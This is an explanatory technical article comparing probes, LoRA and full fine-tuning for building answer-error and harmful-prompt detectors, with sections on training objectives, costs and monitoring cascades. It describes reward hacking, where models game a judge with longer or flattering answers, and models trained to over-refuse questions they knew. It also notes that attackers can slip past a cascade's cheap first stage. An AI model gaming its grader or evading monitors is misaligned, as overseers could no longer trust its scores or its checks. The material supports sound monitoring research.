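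LoRA seems to make a detector only slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning does. Alderete and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder of 400 million parameters each to label prompts safe or unsafe, using 29,095 prompts and up to 15 random seeds per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than LoRA. For the encoder only, they also chose both learning rates with the same search, and the two methods were then equivalent within a margin they had fixed in advance. These results cover only small models and one task. They cite a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which LoRA did clearly worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics.

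### Choosing the training objective

The objective determines what a training example looks like and what the company has at the end:

| Objective | One training example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head | A question and answer, with the label "wrong" | A separate detector |
| Yes-or-no token | A question and answer, then "Is this answer correct?", with the target "no" | A separate detector |
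| Verdict in a fixed format | A question with two answers, with the target "Verdict: B" | A separate judge |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | A question with a better and a worse answer | A changed assistant |
| Reinforcement learning from a judge | A question alone; the model writes answers and a judge grades them | A changed assistant |

A classification head is a small new layer on top of the model's last activation. It has the same form as a probe, but training also adjusts the layers underneath, so the activations become easier to classify.

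The yes-or-no objective needs no new layer. The engineer adds a question after the answer and trains the model to give the right token a high probability. If the model's raw scores are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", its probability that the answer is correct is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 0.82. If the answer is wrong, the loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.7, and training shifts probability towards "no". Kapoor and colleagues used the tokens "i" and "ii" for no and yes, and Cunningham and colleagues used "harmful" and "not". Alderete and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between a head and a generated verdict, whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

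A fixed-format verdict can be longer than one token. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their judge to compare two answers and state its choice in a set form. Alderete and colleagues added a one-sentence reason after the verdict, which raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points. An irrelevant sentence of the same length did not raise accuracy, so the gain did not come from the extra tokens alone. Because the verdict comes first, the company can avoid the cost of generating the reason by stopping the model after the verdict.

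Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers that a person or a judge has ranked. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

L = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and β is a constant. At the start the two models are the same, the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the better answer from −20 to −14 and lowers that of the worse one from −22 to −26. The bracket is then 6 + 4 = 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31. To use DPO, the support company would need two answers to each question, whereas its 3,000 grades are for single answers. It could have the assistant write a second answer to each question and ask a judge which is better.

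In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, and a grader assigns each one a reward. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only when the model is right more than half the time. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For example, a model might answer "Rome" six times out of eight and "I don't know" twice. If the grader accepts "Rome", the average reward is 0.875 and "Rome" becomes more likely. If the grader rejects it, the average is 0.125 and "I don't know" becomes more likely.

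Across 814 runs, this training mostly taught the models when to abstain. Models trained with the answer key chose which new questions to answer no better than the untrained model did by sampling 32 answers and abstaining where they disagreed most. Giving the graders the answers led to about one more corrected answer per hundred questions. Yue and Vance also fitted a linear probe to the untrained model's activations, using the same 750 labelled questions, and had the model abstain based on the probe's score. On two of the three datasets, the reward was within 0.4 points out of 100 of that from training with the answer key, and on the third it was four to six points higher. A probe therefore did at least as well as reinforcement learning at deciding when to abstain on short factual questions. This is weaker evidence about longer answers, where training can also change how the model writes.

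The engineer could train the assistant itself to flag harmful requests alongside its main task, rather than build a separate detector. Cunningham and colleagues instead branched off the last layers, because training the main model could harm its performance, makes it harder to patch and complicates an already complex training process.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Labels for one narrow task say nothing about how the model should behave elsewhere, so many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

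KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v))

Here p(v) is the original model's probability that the next token is v, q(v) is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training minimises the task loss plus a constant times the divergence. In reinforcement learning, it maximises the reward minus a constant times the divergence. DPO has no separate penalty, but its formula already measures every change relative to the frozen copy.

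If the original model p gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the fine-tuned model q gives them 90% and 10%, then KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.23. Swapping the two models gives 0.31, because the divergence is not symmetric.

Kapoor and colleagues tested such a penalty on LoRA models that predict whether an answer is correct. It cut average calibration error over six base models from 29.9% to 10.8% but barely improved how well the confidences ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 70.2% to 71.6%. The models trained without the penalty may have become overconfident because training was long, with 10,000 steps of 32 examples amounting to at least 16 passes through about 20,000 graded answers. If so, a shorter run or rescaling the scores afterwards might achieve part of the same gain in calibration.

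According to the appendix of their paper, the penalty that Kapoor and colleagues label "KL" in their results table is actually the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applied only to the tokens of the answer. This is the mean of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2 is the average of the two distributions. For the example above it is 0.06. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, whereas the KL divergence can become very large if one model gives a token almost no probability and the other does not. Kapoor and colleagues found that the KL divergence in either direction performed worse.

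A KL penalty acts only on the training texts and sums the changes across all of them, so it can allow a large change in a small category. Yue and Vance used a KL penalty, and some of their models still stopped answering almost every question of one kind.

### Testing for overfitting and format learning

A model that overfits does much better on its training examples than on new ones. During training, its loss on the training answers keeps falling while its loss on the validation answers starts to rise, and its confidence moves towards 0% or 100%. Engineers can limit this by keeping the version with the lowest validation loss. LoRA with 256 human labels raised the average accuracy of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges from 0.550 to 0.724, so small training sets don't always lead to overfitting.

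Yue and Vance measured pure memorisation with an artificial grader. It rewarded 35% of all wrong answers, selected by an arbitrary code computed from the question and the answer, so there was no pattern to learn. The models memorised which wrong answers were rewarded for each training question. After training, 83–85% of their wrong answers to those questions earned a reward, compared with 35–36% on new questions, which is chance.

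Test prompts that also appear in the training data can hide overfitting. Alderete and colleagues used a public dataset in which 219 of the 1,964 test rows repeated a prompt from the training data, 34 of them with a different label. They removed these duplicates before testing.

Even a clean test set doesn't measure how a model handles other kinds of data. On prompts from the same dataset, all of Alderete and colleagues' fine-tuned models beat an 8-billion-parameter model prompted for a verdict. But the fine-tuned models wrongly flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that look harmful as unsafe, compared with 2–3% for the prompted model. Repeated unsafe prompts in the training data may have contributed. The engineer should therefore also test the model on right answers that look suspicious, such as very short ones or ones about rare products.

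Learning the answer format can also look like learning the task. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 24-billion-parameter judge gave only 0.3% of its outputs in the expected format before fine-tuning, and all of them afterwards. The accuracy of its preferences, outside one set of safety comparisons, rose only from 0.690 to 0.715. A test that counts unreadable outputs as errors would have shown a much larger improvement. To separate the two effects, an engineer can compare the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to the verdict words, so that neither model has to produce a readable sentence.

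### Testing for lost abilities and a bad learning rate

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities unrelated to the new task, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It shows up as lower scores on unrelated tests after training than before. Mukherjee and Sitaram's judge, for example, became much less accurate on safety comparisons. Forgetting matters most when the company changes the assistant itself, because users ask it about many things. A separate detector doesn't need to be able to write poems, but uneven changes to its pretrained features may make it less accurate on unfamiliar questions.

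LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the model may also learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small encoder, on several language tasks in turn. Later training reduced accuracy on the earlier tasks by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But full fine-tuning still gave higher final accuracy across all the tasks, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA. LoRA does not entirely prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a LoRA model trained on mathematics problems had lost about 5.5 points on its earlier abilities by the time its mathematics accuracy peaked.

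Some of the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA may come from the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares them over a range of learning rates instead of only the rate at which each learns best. In its experiments, lowering the rate made full fine-tuning forget less, and some version of the fully fine-tuned model always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. This required using the same optimiser (the algorithm that computes the updates) as in pretraining. LoRA's advantage in the BERT experiment might therefore have been smaller if full fine-tuning had used a lower rate.

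A learning rate that is too high can also make training collapse, so that the model gives every text the same label. One that is too low leaves the model close to where it started. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning in earlier experiments. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that the best rate stays roughly constant across ranks under some choices of initialisation and scaling. Under others it is inversely proportional to the rank, so going from rank 8 to rank 16 means halving the rate. The paper also identifies a set-up in which a rate found with LoRA carries over to full fine-tuning, which avoids a compute-intensive search.

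The engineer might try four or five learning rates, each about three times the last, with two or three random seeds for each. For every run she should record both the validation score on the new task and the score on unrelated tasks. If a slightly lower rate scores half a point worse on the new task but five points better on the unrelated tasks, it is probably the better choice for the assistant.

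### Testing for the judge's mistakes

When the labels or rewards come from a judge, the model can learn to raise the judge's score without giving better answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can increase the score by making answers longer or more flattering while their true quality stays the same or falls.

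*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for this by grading the same answers with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one from another model family. It repeats the grading every 20 training steps on questions unlike the training data. Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 6.5 to 8.5 while the stronger judge's falls from 6.0 to 5.5. If the training judge scored every answer half a point too high, that could explain the initial gap, but not why the two averages then moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge may also be biased, so the company should have staff grade a sample too.

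*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern in models trained with small judges of 1.7 billion parameters. The models eventually earned very high rewards from these judges. When the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the models' scores from a much stronger judge dropped to a very low level. Those scores fell less when the small judge reasoned first, but they still declined as training went on.

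DPO can also pass on a judge's errors. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a judge to label pairs from a benchmark in which the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The judge's labels were right only 53% of the time. A small model trained on these labels matched human preferences on 46% of 80 held-out pairs, compared with 83% for the same model trained on human labels.

A judge's bias can also affect one kind of question while the overall figures look normal. Yue and Vance found that Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions when trained with a lenient judge, against 11 when trained with the answer key. A stricter judge could reduce these errors, but it can also reject correct answers. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers that it rated at least 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated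 that answer at 96%, and it rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After this training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former-state capitals that it had known, but still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance took the judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting and changed only the twelve about former states. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former states' capitals that it had previously answered correctly when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Strictness alone can cause some of this loss. Rejecting answers at random until Llama abstained as often as it did under the strictest judges made it stop correctly answering half of these questions. The problem was not visible in accuracy or the overall abstention rate, and a majority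 vote of five judges did not prevent it because the judges shared a tendency to reject these answers.

To find such gaps, the engineer can take questions that the assistant answered correctly before training, sort them by topic, and count the refusals in each topic after training. She can then block the words "I don't know" to find out whether the knowledge is still there. With them blocked, Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of the former states it had refused to answer questions about.

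## What each approach costs

A probe and a fine-tuned model can learn from the same graded examples, so their resource needs differ only in computation, memory and storage. The difference is moderate during training but can reach a factor of a million in use, though only if the model that supplies the activations is already running for another purpose.

### Training

Engineers usually estimate computation by counting individual multiplications and additions, called operations. For each token, a forward pass takes about two operations per weight, and full training takes about six. The extra four come from the backward pass, which uses two to compute how the activations affect the loss and two to compute how the weights affect it. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so it skips most of the last two and takes about four in total.

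Suppose the support company's assistant has 23.6 billion weights, and its 3,000 graded answers average 400 tokens each, including the questions, for a total of 1.2 million tokens. Collecting activations takes 2 × 23.6 billion × 1.2 million operations, or about 5.7 × 10¹⁶. One epoch of full fine-tuning, meaning one pass through the training data, takes three times as many. Fitting a probe with 5,120 weights in 1,000 passes through the 3,000 averaged activations takes about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations, less than two millionths of the number needed to collect the activations.

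One probe therefore takes about a third of the compute of one epoch of full fine-tuning, or a ninth of a three-epoch run. In practice, most of the saving comes from reusing the activations. Once these are saved, an engineer can try another penalty or random seed without running the language model again. She can also try another pooling rule if she saved the activations for every token. Fine-tuning has to start again for each new setting. If she tries five learning rates with three seeds each, for three epochs, she runs 45 epochs, which takes 135 times the compute of collecting the activations once. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* relied on saved activations to train 100 seeds per design and to run an automated search in which a language model proposed about 2,500 probe designs.

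Collecting activations can take less than a third of the compute of a training epoch. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of an 80-layer model, so collection can stop there, after about 39% of the forward pass.

The fine-tuned detector doesn't have to be as large as the assistant. Collecting activations from a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 billion operations per token, while one epoch of fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes 48 billion. Training the small model for one or two epochs therefore takes less computation than collecting the activations, and training it for three takes about the same.

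A single probe also seems to save little time, judging by running times from McKenzie and colleagues. Training one from saved activations took up to two hours on one A100 GPU, not counting the time to collect the activations on two H100s. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took about two hours on one H100, a faster GPU, and a 12-billion-parameter model took about three. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed experiments and debugging, and debugging costs were highest for the fine-tuned models.

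Memory can matter more than the number of operations, because it determines what hardware the company needs. At two bytes per weight, the frozen 23.6-billion-parameter model takes 47 GB and fits on one 80 GB GPU. Full fine-tuning also stores a gradient and, with the usual optimiser, two running averages for each weight. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per weight, or about 380 GB, before counting activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram used 16 B200 GPUs to fine-tune their judge of this size, whereas their LoRA runs each used a single GPU. Training a probe takes even less memory, because the language model doesn't have to be loaded once the activations are saved to disk. The Gemini team trained probes on small single-machine set-ups and evaluated them on ordinary processors.

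Very long texts greatly reduce this advantage. When the Gemini team trained an attention probe on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to write software to move them in and out. Training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts. The team avoided this expense by designing probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

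### Storage

The finished probe can be tiny. For their 23.6-billion-parameter judge, Mukherjee and Sitaram compare a fully fine-tuned checkpoint of 94 GB with a probe of 41 parameters, which takes 164 bytes. (Both figures assume four bytes per number, and a checkpoint saved at two bytes per weight would take 47 GB.)

The probe is this small because it reads only 40 numbers, one from each of the model's layers. The method gets each number by applying the model's own output layer to that layer's activation, which gives an early version of the verdict. The probe learns one weight per number, plus a constant. A second probe in the same paper compresses an activation to 48 numbers and learns 49 parameters, but it also has to store about 1 MB of instructions for the compression. An ordinary linear probe on 5,120 numbers takes about 20 KB.

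A LoRA adapter for a model of this size typically takes a few hundred megabytes. Ten detectors would take 940 GB as full checkpoints, a few gigabytes as adapters or 200 kilobytes as linear probes.

The activations used to train a probe take up far more space than the probe itself. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations, more than the size of four of those 94 GB checkpoints. They paid less than $10 a month for this, so the cost of storage is unlikely to determine which method to use.

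Storing activations can slow the work down. For the company's 3,000 answers, saving every token's activation takes about 490 GB for all 40 layers, compared with 12 GB for one layer. The Gemini team recommends keeping activations on disk for probes that read a single layer. It notes that researchers at Anthropic, who trained probes on many layers at once, recommended recomputing activations during training because storage and loading times grow with the number of layers. Recomputing gives up the savings from reuse, since each pass through the data then requires a forward pass through the model, which takes about a third as much computation as an epoch of full fine-tuning.

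### Use

Probes and separate monitor models both use compute in every conversation they check. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter assistant has activations 8,192 numbers wide. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 16,384 operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, just under a million times as many. This is the "six orders of magnitude" that McKenzie and colleagues report.

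The ratio depends on the size of the monitor. It would be about 120,000 for a monitor with 1 billion parameters and 8.5 million for one with 70 billion. The type of probe matters less. An attention probe has two learned vectors, so it takes about 33,000 operations per token, which halves the ratio.

McKenzie and colleagues also leave out the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This makes little difference in their data, where no text exceeds 4,000 tokens. By their formula, including it would more than double the computation for the 8-billion-parameter monitor on a text of 100,000 tokens, so the probe's advantage grows with length.

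Replacing the 8-billion-parameter monitor with the probe cuts the computation used for monitoring by a factor of about a million, but it cuts the whole service's computation by only about a tenth. The assistant itself takes 140 billion operations per token, to which the monitor adds 11% and the probe about 0.00001%.

Even the monitor costs the support company very little. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour would run it over 1,000 answers of 400 tokens each in 16 seconds, for about a cent. Having staff check 150 of those answers at $2 each would cost $300. The company should choose whichever detector finds more of the errors, because a small gain in accuracy is worth far more than the computation. A provider with a billion such conversations a day would need about 185 of these GPUs running constantly for the monitor alone, so the probe's saving matters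 at that scale.

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give the following figures for detectors that read the user's prompt:

| Detector | Added computation, as a share of the main model's |
|---|---|
| Mean or EMA probe | 0.1% |
| Separate model, extra small | 0.6% |
| Separate model, small | 2% |
| Suffix probe | 3% |
| One retrained last layer | 4.25% |
| Separate model, medium | 9% |
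| Separate model, large | 25% |

The figures for the mean and EMA probes and for the retrained layer are illustrative, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the model. The 0.1% is thousands of times higher than an operation count would suggest for a linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. The suffix probe takes more compute because the whole model has to process the added question. For example, a 30-token suffix after a 1,000-token prompt adds 3%. The retrained layer also uses a suffix, and the remaining 1.25% would be one layer's share of the compute in an 80-layer model.

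The Gemini team reports that its probes cost over 10,000 times less than language-model classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues found a ratio 100 times larger, but the two ratios are not directly comparable. The Gemini paper appears to measure cost by the price of calling the language model, and its probes need more computation than linear probes. They first pass each activation through a small network with layers 100 units wide, which takes about 100 times as many operations as the single weighted sum in a linear probe.

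An attention probe can also use little compute while the assistant is still writing. Its score is a weighted average, so it needs only two running totals for each attention head, one of the weighted values and one of the weights. Each new token adds to both totals, so the probe never has to go back to earlier tokens. The Gemini team gives an update rule based on this idea, and its total compute grows in proportion to the length of the text.

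Besides computation, the approaches differ in how much they delay the reply. When the detector reads only the prompt, a small separate model can run alongside the assistant without delaying the reply, whereas a suffix requires extra computation by the main model and may delay it. When the detector reads the reply, Cunningham and colleagues note that a probe or a retrained last layer can score each token as the model writes it. A separate model lags by at least one forward pass.

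The next table compares detectors built from the support company's 23.6-billion-parameter assistant. All the figures are rough estimates from the rules above. The last column assumes that the assistant is already running and that the detector needs no added text.

| Method | Training operations per token | Size of the stored detector | Added operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 47 billion once, then almost none | 20 kilobytes | 10,000 |
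| One retrained last layer | 47 billion once, then 3.5 billion per epoch | 2 GB | 1.2 billion |
| LoRA detector | 94 billion per epoch | A few hundred megabytes | 47 billion |
| Fully fine-tuned detector | 142 billion per epoch | 94 GB | 47 billion |

A detector trained with LoRA takes less compute to train and less space to store than a fully fine-tuned one, but no less compute to run. The adapters change the activations, so the model has to process the conversation a second time with the adapters switched on.

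Fine-tuning the assistant adds no computation per token. With LoRA, the company can add the correction BA to the original matrix W once, and the result is the same size as W. If this training prevents enough errors, it may cost less overall than any detector, since a person or system must also handle each flag a detector raises.

### When the saving in use shrinks or disappears

A probe takes little extra compute only if the 70-billion-parameter model is already processing the conversation and producing the activations the probe needs. Otherwise, running the model just for the probe takes 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter monitor. Stopping at layer 31 of 80 reduces this to about 54 billion, still more than three times as many as the monitor.

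A judge model often runs only to produce a grade, so its forward passes count toward the probe's computation. Mukherjee and Sitaram count two passes per comparison for their probe, one for each order of the two answers, and the same number for the LoRA and fully fine-tuned judges. The probe needs less training and storage than those judges, but just as many passes in use. Asking the judge once for a plain verdict takes one pass, and taking a majority vote of five takes five.

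The saving also disappears if the company can't read the activations, and many companies rent a model through an interface that returns only text. To use a probe, such a company would have to run an open-weight model alongside the rented one and pay to process every conversation with it. It would then usually make more sense to fine-tune that second model as well, unless labels are scarce or the company wants many detectors, because many linear probes can share one forward pass while each adapter needs its own.

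How much compute added text takes depends on where it goes. Serving software can keep its intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so a 20-token question at the end of a 400-token conversation adds about 5% to the compute for processing the conversation. Putting the question first changes the context of every later token, so the model has to process all 420 tokens. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues counted the compute for processing the whole conversation when they assessed their prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor, because its prompt did not keep the conversation's original format. They note that asking at the end might take less compute but could change how well the monitor works.

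Having the model reason before the probe reads its activations takes more compute than asking it a short question. Writing 500 tokens of analysis more than doubles the work on a 400-token conversation. It also takes longer than reading 500 tokens would, because the model has to write them one at a time. Uddin and colleagues' frozen-model method also adds compute at use, because its 17 passes take about 17 times as much as a LoRA classifier that reads the text once.

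A probe also has a recurring cost if it needs refitting after model updates. The company must collect activations again each time, but it can reuse its labels as long as they describe the texts themselves.

### Cascades

An operator doesn't have to choose between a cheap detector and an accurate one. In a cascade, the cheap detector scores every case and passes only some of them to the expensive one. The average cost per case is

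total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the fraction of cases passed on. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second stage is a classifier as large as the main model, and the probe passes on 5% of cases. The cascade costs 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or 5.1% of the main model's cost. Running the second stage on everything would cost 100%.

Almost all of that 5.1% comes from the cases passed on. Passing on 2.5% of cases instead would halve the total, while reducing the probe's own share to zero would hardly change it. A better first stage is therefore worthwhile only if it passes on noticeably fewer cases. One retrained layer, at 4.25%, would have to pass on no more than 0.85% of cases to match that 5.1%.

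Cunningham and colleagues calculate f from harmless prompts alone, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. This wouldn't work for the support company, where 10% of answers are wrong. If its probe passes on 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, f is 16%, but calculating it from the right answers alone would give 10%.

In the experiments, the first stage of the cascade sent every prompt that scored above a threshold to the second stage, and the system treated the rest as harmless. The second stage was the best classifier, a fully trained model as large as the main one. With either an EMA probe or one retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth as much compute as the second stage alone, with no significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the EMA probe was best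 when total compute had to stay below 5% of the large model's.

Some of these cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes. Suppose the large classifier alone would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts. If the probe passes on only 500 of the 10,000, and the two make their errors independently, the cascade wrongly flags about 5. But the cascade also misses every harmful prompt that the probe doesn't pass on. If the probe passes on 95 of 100 harmful prompts and the large classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 86.

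McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median to a second detector, a language-model monitor, and averaged the two scores for those cases. This usually performed as well as the monitor alone with a half to a third of the computation. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, for example, did as well when it read 40% of cases as when it read them all. Combining the probe with a weaker monitor also outperformed either one alone. Adding the probe did not make the strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, more accurate, but the combination came close to that monitor's accuracy with less computation.

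Their saving is smaller than Anthropic's partly because so many cases went to the second stage. The rule for choosing cases also suits their test data better than real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the median one is ordinary, and the rule would send ordinary conversations to the second stage instead of doubtful ones. An operator could instead send the conversations whose scores are closest to the threshold for raising a flag.

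The Gemini team set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe cleared prompts below the lower threshold and flagged those above the upper one, and a prompted language model classified the rest. To choose the thresholds, the team started with the language model classifying every prompt, then switched prompts to the probe, working inward from both ends of the score range. At each step, the team chose the end where switching would add less error per language model call saved.

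A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, it passed on about 2% of prompts to Flash, if those prompts were of average length. For the cascade with the lowest error, the paper gives the share passed on as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the cost would be about a twelfth or a thirtieth of Flash's. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost, even though the team counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

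The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The team drew its cost curves from the test data, and most of their points have overlapping uncertainty ranges.

Cascades also give attackers a new target, because a prompt that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the stronger model. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this but did not test their cascades against attackers trying to get past them. They measured their tenfold saving on a fixed set of prompts. An operator who expects such attacks could lower the first threshold and pass on more cases. If it passed on 20% of cases instead of 5%, the cascade in the example above would use 20.1% of the main model's computation.

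## How changes to a model's features affect each approach

A model's features are pieces of information that its activations represent in a particular form. Fine-tuning adapts the features to the task, which usually raises accuracy on data like the training data but can lower it on unfamiliar data. A probe uses the features as they are, so it can't add information that they lack. It may also stop working when a developer updates the model.

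### Why fine-tuning can do worse on unfamiliar data

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, attribute the loss of accuracy to what they call feature distortion. Fine-tuning a classifier usually starts from a pretrained model and a new, untrained head, the final layer that turns features into a prediction. Training adjusts the head and the features together, but it changes the features of inputs like the training examples more than those of other inputs. The head is fitted to the changed features, so it predicts poorly on the other inputs.

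Suppose an input has two numbers, x1 and x2, and the correct output is y = x1 + x2. For the support company, x1 might be a sign of error in billing answers and x2 a sign that occurs only in answers about a new product. The pretrained model computes one feature, b1·x1 + b2·x2, with b = (1, 1), and the head multiplies it by v. This feature is ideal because setting v = 1 gives the correct output for every input. But every training input is (1, 0), for which the correct output is 1.

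A probe keeps b fixed and fits only v. Its prediction on the training input is v × 1, so it learns v = 1. On the unfamiliar input (0, 1) it predicts 1, which is correct.

Fine-tuning trains v, b1 and b2 together. Say the new head starts at v = 0.1, so the prediction on (1, 0) is 0.1 and training has to raise it. With squared error and gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the numbers change at these rates:

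dv/dt = 2(1 − v·b1)·b1

db1/dt = 2(1 − v·b1)·v

db2/dt = 0

The last rate is zero because x2 is 0 in every training input. Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b1 makes their right-hand sides equal, so v² and b1² grow at the same rate. The difference v² − b1² therefore stays at its starting value, 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. Training ends when v·b1 = 1. These two conditions give v⁴ + 0.99v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.79 and b1 ≈ 1.27.

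The fine-tuned model is right on (1, 0), because 0.79 × 1.27 ≈ 1. On (0, 1) it predicts v·b2 = 0.79 instead of 1, because the head weight v stopped short of 1 when b1 also increased, and b2 stayed at 1. Stopping training earlier would make this error larger, because the prediction on (0, 1) always equals v, which rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.79.

Fitting the head first removes the error. With b frozen, the head reaches v = 1 and the training error is zero. Every rate above contains the factor 1 − v·b1 or is already zero, so the fine-tuning that follows changes nothing. If the head is only nearly right, fine-tuning distorts the feature a little:

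| Method | Starting v | Final v | Final b1 | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, untrained head | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning, nearly fitted head | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning, fitted head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for models with d input numbers and k features, where each feature is a weighted sum of the inputs and the output is a weighted sum of the features. They assume that the pretrained features are good, meaning close to a set that allows perfect predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and that the shift is large, meaning the unfamiliar data varies in directions that no combination of training inputs covers. They also assume that the training inputs cover fewer than d − k directions and that the head starts at zero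 or at random values.

Under these assumptions, fine-tuning has a high error on the unfamiliar data throughout training, even with infinitely small steps. A probe has a lower error on that data but a higher error on familiar data, because it can't adapt the features to the task. The two-number example has too few dimensions to meet the condition on d − k, but fine-tuning distorts the features in the same way.

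Kumar and colleagues then tested the prediction on ten image datasets with pretrained image models. On familiar images, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and a linear probe 83%. On unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 59% and the probe 66%. Fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model scored about 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones. This method also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning and took about the same amount of computation, since fitting the probe adds little.

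The exceptions fit the theory's assumptions. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than the probe on unfamiliar images when the new dataset closely resembled the training set, and it could also do better when the features came from an older, weaker pretraining method. A probe's advantage therefore depends on the quality of the features and on how much the new data differs from the training data.

Other remedies also keep the model near its starting point. According to *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024), one method averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models after training, but this works only if the original model can already do the task to some extent. A second method fine-tunes with the same objective as pretraining. The paper's own method penalises the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights.

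### Feature distortion in language models

There is less evidence that distortion makes fine-tuned language models less accurate on unfamiliar text. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that fitting a probe before fine-tuning gave better results on unfamiliar text than ordinary fine-tuning, and changed the features less on most datasets. The method was also more accurate than LoRA on familiar text. But in the 2026 experiments by Uddin and colleagues, a classifier on a frozen model was no more robust to a change in the source of reviews than LoRA or full fine-tuning.

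The choice of training objective may explain some of this variation. A new classification head starts untrained, like v = 0.1 in the example. If the engineer instead trains the model to answer "yes" or "no", the head is the model's own pretrained output layer. A capable model already answers such questions fairly well, so its head should need to change less, and training should distort the features less.

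An engineer who prefers a classification head can copy a fitted probe into it before fine-tuning, provided the probe reads the last layer, where the head will sit. If she rescaled the activations before fitting the probe, she has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its activation and adjust the constant so that the head gives the same scores on unscaled activations.

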